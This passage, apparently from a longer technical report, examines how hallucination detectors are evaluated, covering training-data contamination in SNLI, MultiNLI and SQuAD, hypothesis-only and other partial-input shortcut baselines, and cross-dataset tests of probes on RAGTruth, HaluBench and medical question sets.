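|---|---|---|
| Overlap search | Training data | Yes, if the data is public |
| Min-K% Prob and dataset inference | Probability of each token | Only on its base model |
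| Order test | Probability of each token | Only on its base model |
| Completion test | Written output | Only on its base model |
| Original against rewritten or new items | Scores and correct labels | Yes |
| Training split against test split | Scores and correct labels | Yes |

Testing the base model has limited value. A test of FLAN-T5 could reveal what Google trained it on, which is already fairly well documented, but nothing about the fine-tuning data that Vectara hasn't published. Lynx is easier to audit because it generates text and its weights are public, so an auditor could run all of these tests on it except a full overlap search. Only the last two tests are possible for a closed service such as Azure Groundedness.

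### Rewritten and newly collected items

If a detector does well on SNLI because it remembers the items, it should do worse on items that mean the same thing but use different words. An auditor might change the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" to "Several men are in the middle of a football match" and keep the hypothesis and label. Researchers have done this for other benchmarks. *WinoWhat* (2025), for example, is a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

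A drop on the rewritten items could mean that the detector memorised the originals, or that the new wording is harder or has changed the right answer. The auditor can estimate the effect of the rewriting by running the same comparison on a model that hasn't seen SNLI. If that model drops by 3 points and the detector by 8, exposure could explain about 5 points of the detector's drop.

A score that doesn't drop is harder to interpret, because a model can still benefit from memorized items after they are reworded. Palavalli and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large still gained from test items whose answers GPT-3.5 had rewritten. A detector that had seen SNLI could therefore do well on both the original and a reworded version.

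New test items avoid this problem. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and discarded any that shared a 13-word run with OLMo's training data. Two language models wrote hypotheses, partly by following MultiNLI's original instructions, and fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs. The team kept 368 pairs on which everyone agreed, including 168 in MultiNLI's style.

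They used the pairs to study what happens when words are missing, but someone could also score a detector on them. The sample is small, though. A detector that gets 88% right on 168 items has a margin of error of 4.9 points, so only a large drop would be detectable. Keeping only the pairs with full agreement also makes the new set easier than the original, which could hide a real drop.

A detector that trained on MultiNLI's training split would also have an advantage on new items in the same style. If it does equally well on old and new items, that is evidence against memorised answers, but it doesn't mean the detector will do well on contracts.

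### Comparing scores on SNLI's training and test splits

The easiest check compares a detector's scores on SNLI's training and test splits, which are both public. A detector that trained on the training split may score higher on it than on the test split. No developer of the detectors in HalluMix seems to have published this comparison, so the figures below are invented.

An auditor draws 3,000 pairs from each split, with only one pair per caption, because pairs that share a caption aren't independent. The detector gets 91.0% right on the training pairs and 88.5% on the test pairs, a gap of 2.5 points. The standard error of the gap is

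√(0.910 × 0.090/3,000 + 0.885 × 0.115/3,000) = 0.0078

or 0.78 points. The 95% confidence interval is 2.5 ± 1.5, or 1.0 to 4.0 points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, so the detector or its base model has probably trained on some of the training pairs.

If the detector saw only the training split, remembering those pairs wouldn't help it on the test pairs, so the test score isn't necessarily 2.5 points too high.

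Now suppose the detector gets 89.0% on the training pairs. The gap is 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 2.1, so the result is consistent with both no exposure and a modest amount of memorisation. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1 point, the auditor would need about 16,000 pairs from each split, but the test split has only 10,000.

Even a perfectly measured gap of zero wouldn't rule out exposure. In the worst kind of contamination, a detector trains on both splits and could memorize them equally well, which would inflate its test score without producing a gap.

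The check also misses general familiarity with the dataset. A detector trained on half a million SNLI pairs has learned what captions look like and what crowdworkers tend to write when asked for a false sentence. That knowledge helps about equally on both splits. General familiarity is probably the most common kind of exposure, since training on a public training split is normal practice.

The check could easily miss exposure in HHEM-2.1-Open, because FLAN-T5's original collection used at most 30,000 of SNLI's 550,152 training pairs, or about 5%. A random sample of training pairs would consist almost entirely of pairs the model hadn't seen in that collection. Even if exposure raised accuracy on the seen pairs by 10 points, the average would rise by only half a point, too little to detect. HHEM-1.0 would be a better candidate, because the card for its base model lists SNLI as training data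 with no stated limit.

The splits may also differ for reasons unrelated to exposure. Bowman and colleagues had extra annotators check every test pair but only a small share of the training pairs, so the training labels are probably less reliable. A detector that had never seen SNLI might score slightly lower on the training split, and this difference could offset a gap caused by exposure. As with rewritten items, the solution is to run the same comparison on a model that definitely hasn't seen the dataset and subtract its gap.

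Auditors could make the check more sensitive by comparing the detector's scores as well as its accuracy. If the right answer is "faithful", scores of 0.90 and 0.99 both count as correct, but their losses (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) are 0.105 and 0.010. A lower average loss on the training pairs could reveal memorisation that doesn't show up in accuracy, but this comparison still can't detect exposure to both splits or familiarity with the style.

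### Published tests on SNLI, MultiNLI and SQuAD

No published audit of a released model seems to cover SNLI. In the closest experiment, reported in *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) trained BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia text mixed with 100 copies of labelled SNLI items, including some from the test set. They then fine-tuned it on the training items and compared its accuracy on the test items included in that mix with its accuracy on the rest.

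Across SNLI and two sentiment datasets, seen items had a small advantage of 2 to 6 points when the smaller BERT trained on little other text, and this shrank as the amount of Wikipedia text grew. For the larger BERT, the advantage grew with more Wikipedia text, to between 2 and 4 points. A model could also memorize labels without using them. In one case on a sentiment dataset, memorization raised the model's accuracy at filling in the labels by 15 points but improved its score on the actual task by less than 1. A test that finds exposure therefore doesn't measure how much that exposure raised a detector's score.

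For SQuAD, the best evidence comes from Shihab and colleagues' 2026 experiment with Pythia-160m, a very small model. They continued its training with 200 SQuAD items mixed in, four copies of each, and compared these items with 200 they had held back. They also trained a matching model without any SQuAD items, to subtract differences unrelated to exposure.

The exposed items stood out by about 1.0 standard deviations after training on their exact text, 0.7 after training on a paraphrase and 0.4 after training on the words in a shuffled order. Training on only the answers made no detectable difference. An auditor might therefore find traces of reworded SQuAD items that an exact search would miss. But four copies in a short training run leave a much stronger trace than one copy in a huge web collection, so the differences would probably be smaller in a real base model.

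Shihab and colleagues also give a rough formula for how many items an auditor needs for an 80% chance of detecting exposure:

*m* ≈ (2.49/(*αe*))²

Here *α* is the share of the test set that leaked and *e* is the size of the difference in standard deviations. If a tenth of SQuAD leaked word for word, the auditor would need about 600 items. With *e* at 0.44, the figure for shuffled words, the auditor would need about 3,200. The true numbers may be higher, because in the team's checks the formula gave only 54% to 86% of the items needed. An auditor who tests 500 items and finds nothing may simply have tested too few.

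In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis audited MultiNLI more directly by searching OLMo 2's general training text for it and for ANLI, the harder inference dataset that Bespoke-MiniCheck was trained on. They found 21% of MultiNLI's premises, compared with 72% and 71% in the first two parts of ANLI, which take their premises from Wikipedia. They found only 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses in either dataset, so the model had seen many of the source texts but few of the test items.

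The membership scores agreed with the search. For OLMo 3 32B, Min-K%++ was highest on the two parts of ANLI with Wikipedia premises. An auditor without access to the training data could easily have mistaken this for a leak of ANLI itself, and could easily make the same mistake with SQuAD.

The team then tested whether exposure to a premise affected how much accuracy four open models lost when words in the items were removed or shuffled. They compared items whose premises were found in the OLMo text with the rest. In 80 comparisons, only 7 differences were larger than their margin of error, when about 4 would be expected by chance, and they went in both directions. The models could still label many MultiNLI items correctly with all the nouns removed, whether or not the search had found the premise.

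## Baselines that never check the response against its source

A model that labels MultiNLI items correctly with all the nouns removed must be relying on the remaining words, some of which may tend to occur with a particular label. Such words are shortcuts, features that predict the label in one dataset but have no bearing on whether the source supports the response. To look for shortcuts, researchers use a partial-input baseline, which is a new classifier trained and tested with the same part of every item hidden.

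A baseline for a hallucination test can be made by hiding the sources and training a classifier on the responses alone. This classifier can't check a response against its source, so it should do no better than always giving the most common label. If it does better, the dataset contains either shortcuts or responses that can be judged from general knowledge. A detector trained on the same dataset with the sources included may have learned the same shortcuts.

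### Guessing SNLI labels from the hypothesis

In 2018, two teams tested classifiers on SNLI with the premises hidden. Gururangan and colleagues used the simple classifier that also sorted SNLI's test items into easy and hard ones. It reached 67.0% accuracy, nearly double the 34.3% from always choosing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network and got 69.0%. The shortcuts in MultiNLI are weaker. On genres that also appear in its training data, the simple classifier scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% from always choosing the most common label.

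Poliak and colleagues looked for single words that give the label away. For each word, they calculated how often it came with each label:

*p*(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

"Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" appeared 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. "Tall" appeared in neutral examples 93% of the time, and "instrument" appeared in entailments 90% of the time.

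These patterns come from how crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. Many of the captions describe people doing something, so an easy way to write a false sentence is to say they are asleep. For a sentence that might be true, workers often added a detail or a reason. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the neutral hypothesis adds that she does it to help provide for her family. For a sentence that had to be true, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument". Length is also a clue, since about half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

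In a detection test that merges neutral and contradiction into "hallucinated", the words "nobody" and "tall" or a long sentence would point to that label, and "instrument" would point to "faithful". Neither team measured accuracy with these two labels. Merging the labels can't lower the classifier's accuracy, but always choosing the larger class now scores 66%, so the classifier's lead over that baseline could be much smaller than it was with three labels.

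Shortcuts learned from SNLI can also work on data that looks new. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes a hypothesis-only classifier, built on BERT and trained on SNLI, that scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contain some of the same patterns as the crowdworkers', in a stronger form. Because developers often use language models to write example hallucinations, a detector trained on SNLI could have an unfair advantage on a test set created years later.

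A model can also do well on SNLI without these shortcuts. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced ANLI, trained the language model RoBERTa on ANLI alone. It got 83.5% right on SNLI, while a version trained and tested without premises got only 47.0%, so most of the first model's success must have come from using the premise. Bespoke-MiniCheck was also trained on ANLI, which makes it more plausible that its high SNLI score reflects real skill at inference.

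### Why shortcuts reward label exposure

A detector can learn that "nobody" goes with contradiction only by seeing hypotheses with their labels, so exposure to the text alone isn't enough. The hypothesis-only classifier is an extreme case of label exposure. It trained on half a million labelled items and gets two thirds of the test right without seeing the premises, which it would need to do the actual task. A competent detector would gain much less from label exposure, since a shortcut helps only on items it would otherwise get wrong.

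A shortcut helps a detector on any item with the right cue, including test items it has never seen, whereas memorising a training pair helps only if that pair or something close to it appears in the test. Searching for test items or comparing SNLI's training and test splits therefore wouldn't reveal that a detector relies on the word "nobody".

Shortcuts also do more harm than memorisation on new text. A memorised caption neither helps nor hinders a detector in judging a lease, but a detector that has learned to treat negation as a sign of error may reject "The tenant may not sublet the flat" even though the lease forbids subletting.

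None of this proves that real detectors use the shortcuts. A successful partial-input baseline shows that a cue exists, not that models rely on it (*Auditing Failure Attribution*, 2026). Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested for such reliance in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took items that a hypothesis-only model labelled correctly and edited the premise so that the right label changed. Models trained on full items could predict the new label, even when the hypothesis strongly suggested the old one.

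The results for the seven detectors in HalluMix are consistent with this more reassuring interpretation, since none of them came close to a 14-point drop on SNLI-hard. A tester could check any detector more directly by pairing the response "Nobody is in the street" with a source that describes an empty street. A detector that relies on the word "nobody" would wrongly flag the response.

### SQuAD without the question or the passage

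*How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) reports similar tests on reading datasets. The tests kept the model and format the same but replaced either the questions or the passages with random ones. For SQuAD, the replacement passages were random words with possible answers scattered among them.

A strong model of the time scored 79.1 out of 100 on normal SQuAD items, but only 14.8 when given just the passage and 4.0 when given just the question. On some other datasets, models did far better with part of the input missing. A model that never saw the real question got more than half the answers right on 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of short artificial stories. Kaushik and Lipton conclude that SQuAD is unusually well designed.

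That verdict applies to finding an answer in a passage, which is nearly impossible without the question. Judging whether an answer is supported is a different task with only two labels. The closest published test concerns the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) reports that a classifier given only the question correctly judged whether it was answerable 63.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% for guessing and 94.1% for a full model. The wording of a question is therefore some guide to whether it is answerable, even though Rajpurkar and colleagues had crowdworkers make the unanswerable questions look like answerable ones.

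Converting SQuAD into a hallucination test can add new shortcuts, because the method used to produce wrong answers may leave traces. Poliak and colleagues found an example in an inference dataset whose makers had swapped words automatically. One swap turned "That is the way the system works" into "That is the way the system creations". The hypothesis-only model did better than guessing on this dataset, apparently in part by detecting bad grammar. In a sample of 50 hypotheses that it correctly labelled as not entailed, only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that it correctly labelled as entailed.

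A response-only classifier could also reject "Wind causes precipitation to fall" from general knowledge rather than a quirk of wording. Nobody seems to have published a response-only baseline for HalluMix, so it is unclear how much either would help such a classifier on the dataset's SQuAD items.

### Text similarity on HaluEval

The most ambitious recent attempt to measure shortcuts in hallucination benchmarks is *PARALLAX*, by Khizar Hussain and Murat Kantarcioglu, from May 2026. It covers 22 detection methods, 12 models and six datasets, although only Llama 3.3 70B was tested with all 22 methods. Most of the methods use a model's internal states or word probabilities. To see how much of their success could come from surface text alone, the two researchers calculated a score that ignores the model:

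*s* = cos(tfidf(hallucinated answer), tfidf(reference answer))

TF-IDF turns a text into a list of word weights, with rare words counting more than common ones. The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 if they have the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. One HaluEval example has the right answer "U.S. Highway 60" and the hallucinated answer "U.S. Highway 70". If "U.S." and "Highway" each have a weight of 1 and the numbers each have a weight of 3, the cosine similarity of the two answers is (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 9), or about 0.18.

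The baseline had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that a high score on HaluEval is weak evidence that a method detects hallucinations.

The formula is a strange basis for that conclusion because it requires both answers, labeled as faithful or hallucinated, whereas someone using a detector has one response and no reference answer. It also produces one number for each pair, while AUROC requires separate scores for faithful and hallucinated responses. The researchers may have compared each response with the reference answer, but then a right answer identical to the reference would always score 1, and the AUROC should be close to 1 wherever the dataset supplies such pairs. On MedHallu, a medical dataset of paired answers, it is only 0.71. So it is unclear exactly what the 0.98 measures.

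A second experiment gives clearer evidence. DRIFT, the researchers' own probe, had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval when the dataset supplied the answers, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own. Some of the drop may have other causes, such as subtler mistakes in the new answers, but a drop this large is a good reason to distrust the original score.

The researchers blame prompts that contain both the right and the hallucinated answer. HaluEval doesn't require such prompts, so the problem is with their set-up. In *HaluEval*'s own tests, the model judges one answer, chosen at random from the two.

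Showing one answer at a time wouldn't necessarily remove every shortcut. ChatGPT's instructions allowed a hallucinated answer to be about five words longer than the right one, and many right answers are very short. In one published example, "Conservative" becomes "Labour Party". Length could therefore be a clue, and training a classifier only on the answers would be a simple test. The separate clusters of HaluEval answers on Nomic's map suggest such a classifier would do well.

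### Is HaluBench freely generated?

Hussain and Kantarcioglu put more trust in RAGTruth and HaluBench, which they describe as collections of answers that models wrote freely and that were labelled afterwards. A diagram in the paper shows the text-similarity baseline scoring about 0.50 on both datasets, no better than guessing. But the results tables list 0.77 for HaluBench and no score for RAGTruth.

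The description fits RAGTruth but not most of HaluBench, where ChatGPT and GPT-4o produced the hallucinated answers on request. Only about 6% of HaluBench's items come from RAGTruth, and about two thirds come from HaluEval, the dataset that Hussain and Kantarcioglu consider too contaminated to count. They used 500 HaluBench items and don't explain how they chose them. A random sample would have included more than 300 from HaluEval.

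The paper's best result was on HaluBench, where DRIFT and the older probe SAPLMA both reached an AUROC of 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B and both averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. The researchers trained each probe on four fifths of the items and tested it on the rest, so the probes had construction exposure and may have learned to recognise how ChatGPT and GPT-4o write wrong answers. This weakens the researchers' claim that the result shows real detection ability, free of the problems in HaluEval.

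DRIFT's score may still be informative. Its AUROC was 0.14 higher than the text baseline's 0.77, and the probe didn't have the reference answer to compare with. But that lead is much smaller than the 0.41 implied by a baseline of 0.50, and a classifier trained on the answers alone might score higher than 0.77. SAPLMA scored just 0.54 on HaluEval when both answers were in the prompt, which doesn't fit the explanation that the probes learned only HaluEval's quirks.

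RAGTruth is a better test of whether the probes catch natural mistakes. DRIFT scored 0.47 on it and SAPLMA scored 0.46. According to the paper's text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, although its main table also contains a 0.78 and a 0.39. The 0.91 is therefore evidence that a probe can learn to separate constructed wrong answers from right ones, but not good evidence that the same probe would work on answers from a real system.

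The mistake about HaluBench may also have made some methods look worse than they are. INSIDE, which scored 0.50 there, has a model answer a question several times and measures how much its internal states vary. This can indicate whether the model is unsure about the question, but not whether GPT-4o changed the answer in the dataset. If the labels apply to the supplied answers, even a good measure of uncertainty should score near 0.50.

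### Predicting errors from the question

Some shortcuts are in the question. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) studies methods that predict, before a model answers a factual question, whether its answer will be correct. This task differs from checking a response against a document because the model has no source text, but the baseline works on the same principle.

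Their measure, the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), is the AUROC of a classifier that predicts whether Llama 3 8B answered a question correctly. Llama answers a set of questions, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong. A much smaller model, with 22.7 million parameters, turns each question into a list of numbers, and the researchers train the classifier to predict the marks from those numbers. The classifier has no access to Llama's answers or internal states.

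Across six datasets, including HaluEval, the AQE ranged from 0.67 to 0.83. Seo and colleagues give several reasons. Llama is better at some subjects than others, so the topic alone helps predict whether its answer is correct. Questions with two possible answers are easier to guess correctly. Some datasets also have incomplete answer lists. For example, a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field has "physics" as its only accepted answer, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A classifier can learn that answers to questions about someone's field are usually marked wrong.

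The researchers then removed some of these clues by dropping certain question types, keeping the training and testing subjects separate, or both. The table compares the AQE with the AUROC of a probe that reads Llama's internal states.

| Dataset | AQE before | AQE after | Probe before | Probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
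| HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Explain | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The paper also gives 0.70 for HotpotQA's original AQE. On ParaRel, a collection of simple fact questions, the probe scores 0.89, but the question alone gives 0.83. The probe's score fell by 0.19 when the test used new subjects. This is consistent with sub-dataset overfitting, in which a high score depends on patterns in which kinds of question in one dataset tend to be answered incorrectly.

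Seo and colleagues subtract the AQE from the probe's AUROC to estimate how much the probe learned about Llama itself. On ParaRel, the difference is 0.06 before the changes and 0.13 after. These figures are rough, because AUROCs aren't additive and the two sources of information may overlap. A probe that relies on the topic can still be useful. If Llama is bad at history, a warning on history questions helps as long as users keep asking the same mix of questions.

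### Shortcuts that a baseline can miss

A partial-input baseline can find shortcuts only in the part of the item it sees. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this with an artificial version of SNLI. They copied each item three times, once with each label, and replaced the premise with the label. A hypothesis-only model can only guess, because it sees the same sentence with three different labels, but a model that sees the whole item can get every answer right by reading the label from the premise, without understanding the hypothesis.

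A premise-only baseline would detect that trick, so they made another version in which it would fail too. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and only the combination revealed the label.

Real SNLI items contain weaker shortcuts of this kind. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. With that word, the model solved 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. In one, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The model correctly chose contradiction because children in SNLI's captions often smile at cameras, although a person couldn't judge the hypothesis from that word alone.

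Feng and colleagues say that readers should treat Kaushik and Lipton's favourable verdict on SQuAD with this caution. HalluMix is an even clearer case, because the number of chunks in the source predicts the label of nearly every SNLI item. A response-only baseline can't detect this pattern.

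## Experiments that train on one dataset and test on another

A baseline can only reveal the shortcuts its designer thought to look for. Researchers can check for all shortcuts at once by training a detector on one dataset and testing it on another that doesn't share them. If the detector depends on quirks of its training data, its score should drop. But the score also drops if the second dataset is harder.

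### Two designs

In a train-by-test matrix, researchers train a copy of the detector on each dataset and test every copy on all of them. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) does this with four sets of medical questions. The detector is a simple probe that predicts, as a language model starts to answer, whether the answer will be wrong. MedMCQA and MedQA contain exam questions, while PubMedQA has a small part labelled by experts and a large part generated automatically ("artificial"). The table gives AUROCs for the model BioMistral.

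| Trained on | PubMedQA (artificial) | PubMedQA (expert) | MedMCQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (artificial) | 0.954 | 0.737 | 0.499 | 0.474 |
| PubMedQA (expert) | 0.764 | 0.868 | 0.539 | 0.494 |
| MedMCQA | 0.632 | 0.491 | 0.722 | 0.614 |
| MedQA | 0.774 | 0.551 | 0.647 | 0.661 |

The probe trained on artificial PubMedQA scores 0.954 on that dataset and 0.499 on MedMCQA, which is no better than guessing. Overfitting explains only part of this 0.455 drop, because even a probe trained on MedMCQA scores only 0.722 there. MedMCQA is harder for this kind of probe, which accounts for 0.232 of the drop. The other 0.223 comes from not having trained on it.

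The second part of that calculation compares two scores in the same column. The test questions, the language model and the type of probe are the same, and only the probe's training data differs. Even if BioMistral had seen MedMCQA before, that wouldn't explain the gap between the scores, because both probes read the same model. HalluMix's scores don't allow this comparison, because nobody retrained the detectors.

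In the other design, researchers train a detector on all the datasets except one, test it on the one left out, and compare the result with that of a detector that was trained on it. This is closer to how developers work, since they usually combine several sources. But the result depends heavily on whether any of the training datasets is similar to the one left out.

Both designs measure the benefit of training on labelled items from the same dataset as the test, not the effect of memorised test items.

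In the medical matrix, BioMistral got only 221 of the 4,918 artificial PubMedQA questions wrong, so the probe trained on them had few errors to learn from. The MedQA probe had 5,835 errors and scored 0.647 on MedMCQA. Some of its advantage over the PubMedQA probe may come from the extra errors, though MedQA is also more like MedMCQA. Training sets of equal size, with equal numbers of errors, would have made the rows easier to compare.

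### How a probe can score well on RAGTruth by recognising the task

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined several probes that had done well on RAGTruth. One was ReDeEP, which estimates how much a model relies on the source text and how much on what it learned in training.

RAGTruth has three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data. With Llama 2 7B, 86% of the business descriptions contain hallucinations, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. A rule based on this difference, which flags every business description and nothing else, had an AUROC of 0.712. Two versions of ReDeEP scored 0.733 and 0.746, and SAPLMA scored 0.704.

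ReDeEP did much worse within each task, scoring 0.636 on answers, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions. Its overall score is higher than all three because AUROC compares pairs of responses, and many pairs combine two tasks. A detector that ranks every business description as suspicious gets most of these mixed pairs right. The team also trained a probe that identified business descriptions perfectly from the model's internal state.

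A plain logistic regression on the model's internal states did better than ReDeEP, scoring 0.795 overall and 0.64 to 0.69 on the separate tasks. No method was best across all the models and datasets, and the more elaborate ones had no clear advantage over the simple probes.

The main results in Vankadaru and colleagues have a similar problem because they pool the four medical datasets. For the model Meditron, the pooled AUROC is 0.796, but probes trained and tested on a single exam dataset score only 0.612 (MedMCQA) and 0.582 (MedQA). Meditron got 73% of the exam questions wrong but only 10% of the PubMedQA questions. Based on the published counts, a rule that flags every exam question and no PubMedQA question would have an AUROC of 0.76.

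### From RAGTruth to SQuAD and back

Dubanowska and colleagues also tested whether probes transfer between RAGTruth and SQuAD. They had each model answer SQuAD questions and used Llama 3 70B to mark the answers against the reference answers. With Llama 2 7B, the methods trained or tuned on RAGTruth scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD. Probes trained on SQuAD scored between 0.45 and 0.50 on RAGTruth. Even on RAGTruth's question-answering part, the task most like SQuAD, these probes scored no higher than 0.51.

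Probes can work on SQuAD, since those trained on it scored 0.66 to 0.69. ReDeEP, however, scored 0.516 on SQuAD whether the team tuned it on RAGTruth or on SQuAD itself. Missing exposure therefore doesn't explain its drop from 0.73; the method doesn't work on SQuAD with this model.

Some of the near-random figures may understate the detectors' performance. One type of probe flagged every RAGTruth response as hallucinated and got an AUROC of exactly 0.5000, which suggests that the team calculated some AUROCs from yes-or-no verdicts instead of suspicion scores. A badly placed threshold can then produce 0.5 even if the probe still ranks hallucinated responses above faithful ones. SAPLMA's result looks more reliable. It also flagged every SQuAD response, but its AUROC was 0.552, so the team evidently used its scores, which barely separated hallucinated responses from faithful ones.

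The labels also differ. RAGTruth's annotators marked claims that the source didn't support, while Llama 3 70B marked answers that didn't match a reference. A probe could lose some accuracy just because "hallucinated" means something different in the second dataset.

Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that none of the methods does better than chance on unfamiliar data, which slightly overstates their own results. SAPLMA, for example, scored 0.653 on business descriptions after training on summaries, higher than the 0.533 it scored after training on business descriptions. But such results are rare in the paper.

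### Leaving one dataset out

Two papers from May 2026 report very different results from leaving out one dataset at a time. In *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to four sets of questions. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) tried to find the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning. Two of their datasets, ProcessBench and PRM800K, contain worked solutions to mathematics problems. The first four rows of the table give macro F1 for SAPLMA and the rest give AUROC for Alvarez and Baheri's detector, all on a 100-point scale.

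| Paper | Test dataset | Trained on it | Left out of training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mi and colleagues | TriviaQA | 77.1 | 73.9 | 3.2 |
| Mi and colleagues | MMLU | 70.0 | 56.2 | 13.8 |
| Mi and colleagues | NQ_Open | 73.0 | 65.8 | 7.2 |
| Mi and colleagues | HaluEval | 75.7 | 67.5 | 8.2 |
| Alvarez and Baheri | ProcessBench | 75.0 | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| Alvarez and Baheri | PRM800K | 99.8 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
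| Alvarez and Baheri | HaluEval | 88.4 | 58.3 | 30.1 |
| Alvarez and Baheri | TruthfulQA | 96.5 | 51.4 | 45.1 |

The losses in Mi and colleagues are modest and uneven. Leaving a dataset out of training lowered the average score of the six detectors they tested this way by 0.6 points on TriviaQA and 11.1 on MMLU. Two detectors did slightly better on TriviaQA when they had not trained on it. The loss was probably smaller on TriviaQA because NQ_Open, which stayed in the training data, also consists of short factual questions, whereas MMLU is multiple-choice and not much like any of the other three datasets.

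Alvarez and Baheri's detector lost far more. Even without that drop, the 99.8 on PRM800K is suspicious, because the same type of detector scored only 75.0 on ProcessBench, which is also about finding mistakes in mathematics. The detector had probably learned something peculiar to PRM800K that it couldn't learn from ProcessBench and the other two datasets.

They also built a "teacher" version that did much better, scoring 59 to 91 on the datasets left out of training. They take this as evidence that the model's internal states contain a general sign of error. But the teacher measures each step's distance from the average of the correct steps, so it needs labels showing which steps are correct before it can score them. Some of its success may come from those labels, and it can't be used on unlabelled text.

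### Detectors that read text

These results may not apply to detectors that read text, such as HHEM or Lynx. A probe learns patterns in one model's internal states, and those patterns may reflect the task or the type of question. A text-reading detector compares a response with its source, which is much the same task in any dataset. There is more reason to expect that skill to transfer, so these detectors need to be tested separately.

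*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) includes one such experiment. The benchmark combines 6,461 responses from six datasets in which people had marked the unsupported words, and it covers six tasks, including summarisation, question answering and translation. The table gives F1 for finding the marked words in five of the test sets. The first two detectors were fine-tuned on RAGTruth. The PsiloQA detector was fine-tuned on the artificial dataset of the same name, and GPT-5-mini was only prompted.

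| Detector | RAGTruth answers | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries | Zhou summaries | Mu-SHROOM answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth-trained Llama 2 13B | 0.865 | 0.835 | 0.323 | 0.357 | 0.435 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.833 | 0.695 | 0.307 | 0.559 | 0.463 |
| PsiloQA | 0.072 | 0.053 | 0.225 | 0.547 | 0.556 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.603 | 0.541 | 0.387 | 0.514 | 0.642 |

The detectors trained on RAGTruth score very well on it and poorly on most of the other datasets. GPT-5-mini's scores vary less across datasets, although its training data may have included some of them.

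Huang and Lane trace much of the problem to how often hallucinations occur in the training data. The RAGTruth-trained model was trained mostly on summaries with few or no unsupported words, and it also flagged few words in datasets with many more. The PsiloQA detector, whose training examples contain hallucinations 96% of the time, flags something in almost every response. That works well on the Zhou summaries, 91% of which contain hallucinations. When the researchers scored whole sentences instead of words, PsiloQA had the best result of any detector on that set, 0.906, which is about what a program that flags everything would get.

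The high RAGTruth scores also warrant caution. The benchmark averages F1 over responses, and a response without hallucinations appears to count as 1 if the detector flags nothing and 0 if it flags anything. In HaluBench, 82% of the RAGTruth items are faithful. If the share is similar in this benchmark, a program that flags nothing would score about 0.82 on the RAGTruth responses, only slightly below the two detectors trained on RAGTruth.

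### How a change in the hallucination rate causes false alarms

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a detector classifies every response as either suspicious or clean, and it classifies 90% of hallucinated responses and 20% of faithful ones as suspicious.

The detector trains on 1,000 examples, of which 960 are hallucinated, the same share as in PsiloQA. Of the hallucinated examples, 96 look clean, as do 32 of the 40 faithful ones. So 96 of the 128 clean-looking examples, or 75%, are hallucinated. A detector that learns this correctly and flags any response with more than a 50% chance of being hallucinated will flag every response, including the clean-looking ones.

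Someone then uses the detector on 1,000 new responses, of which 180 are hallucinated. It flags all 1,000, which produces 820 false alarms. Flagging only the suspicious-looking responses would have caught 162 of the 180 hallucinations with 164 false alarms. The detector gives each clean-looking response a 75% chance of being hallucinated, but only 18 of the 674 (2.7%) are.

The detector tells the two kinds of response apart equally well on both datasets. Its AUROC is 0.85 on each, because suspicious-looking responses still get higher scores than clean-looking ones. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would fix the problem. A change in the hallucination rate can therefore sharply lower F1 or accuracy, but it can't by itself explain why the BioMistral probe's AUROC fell to 0.499.

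We don't know how much of the loss in SHAM-Bench a new threshold would recover. Huang and Lane report F1 rather than AUROC because some of their detectors mark words without giving a score. They recommend training data with a hallucination rate close to the rate expected in use. That helps only if the developer knows this rate, which may differ between customers.

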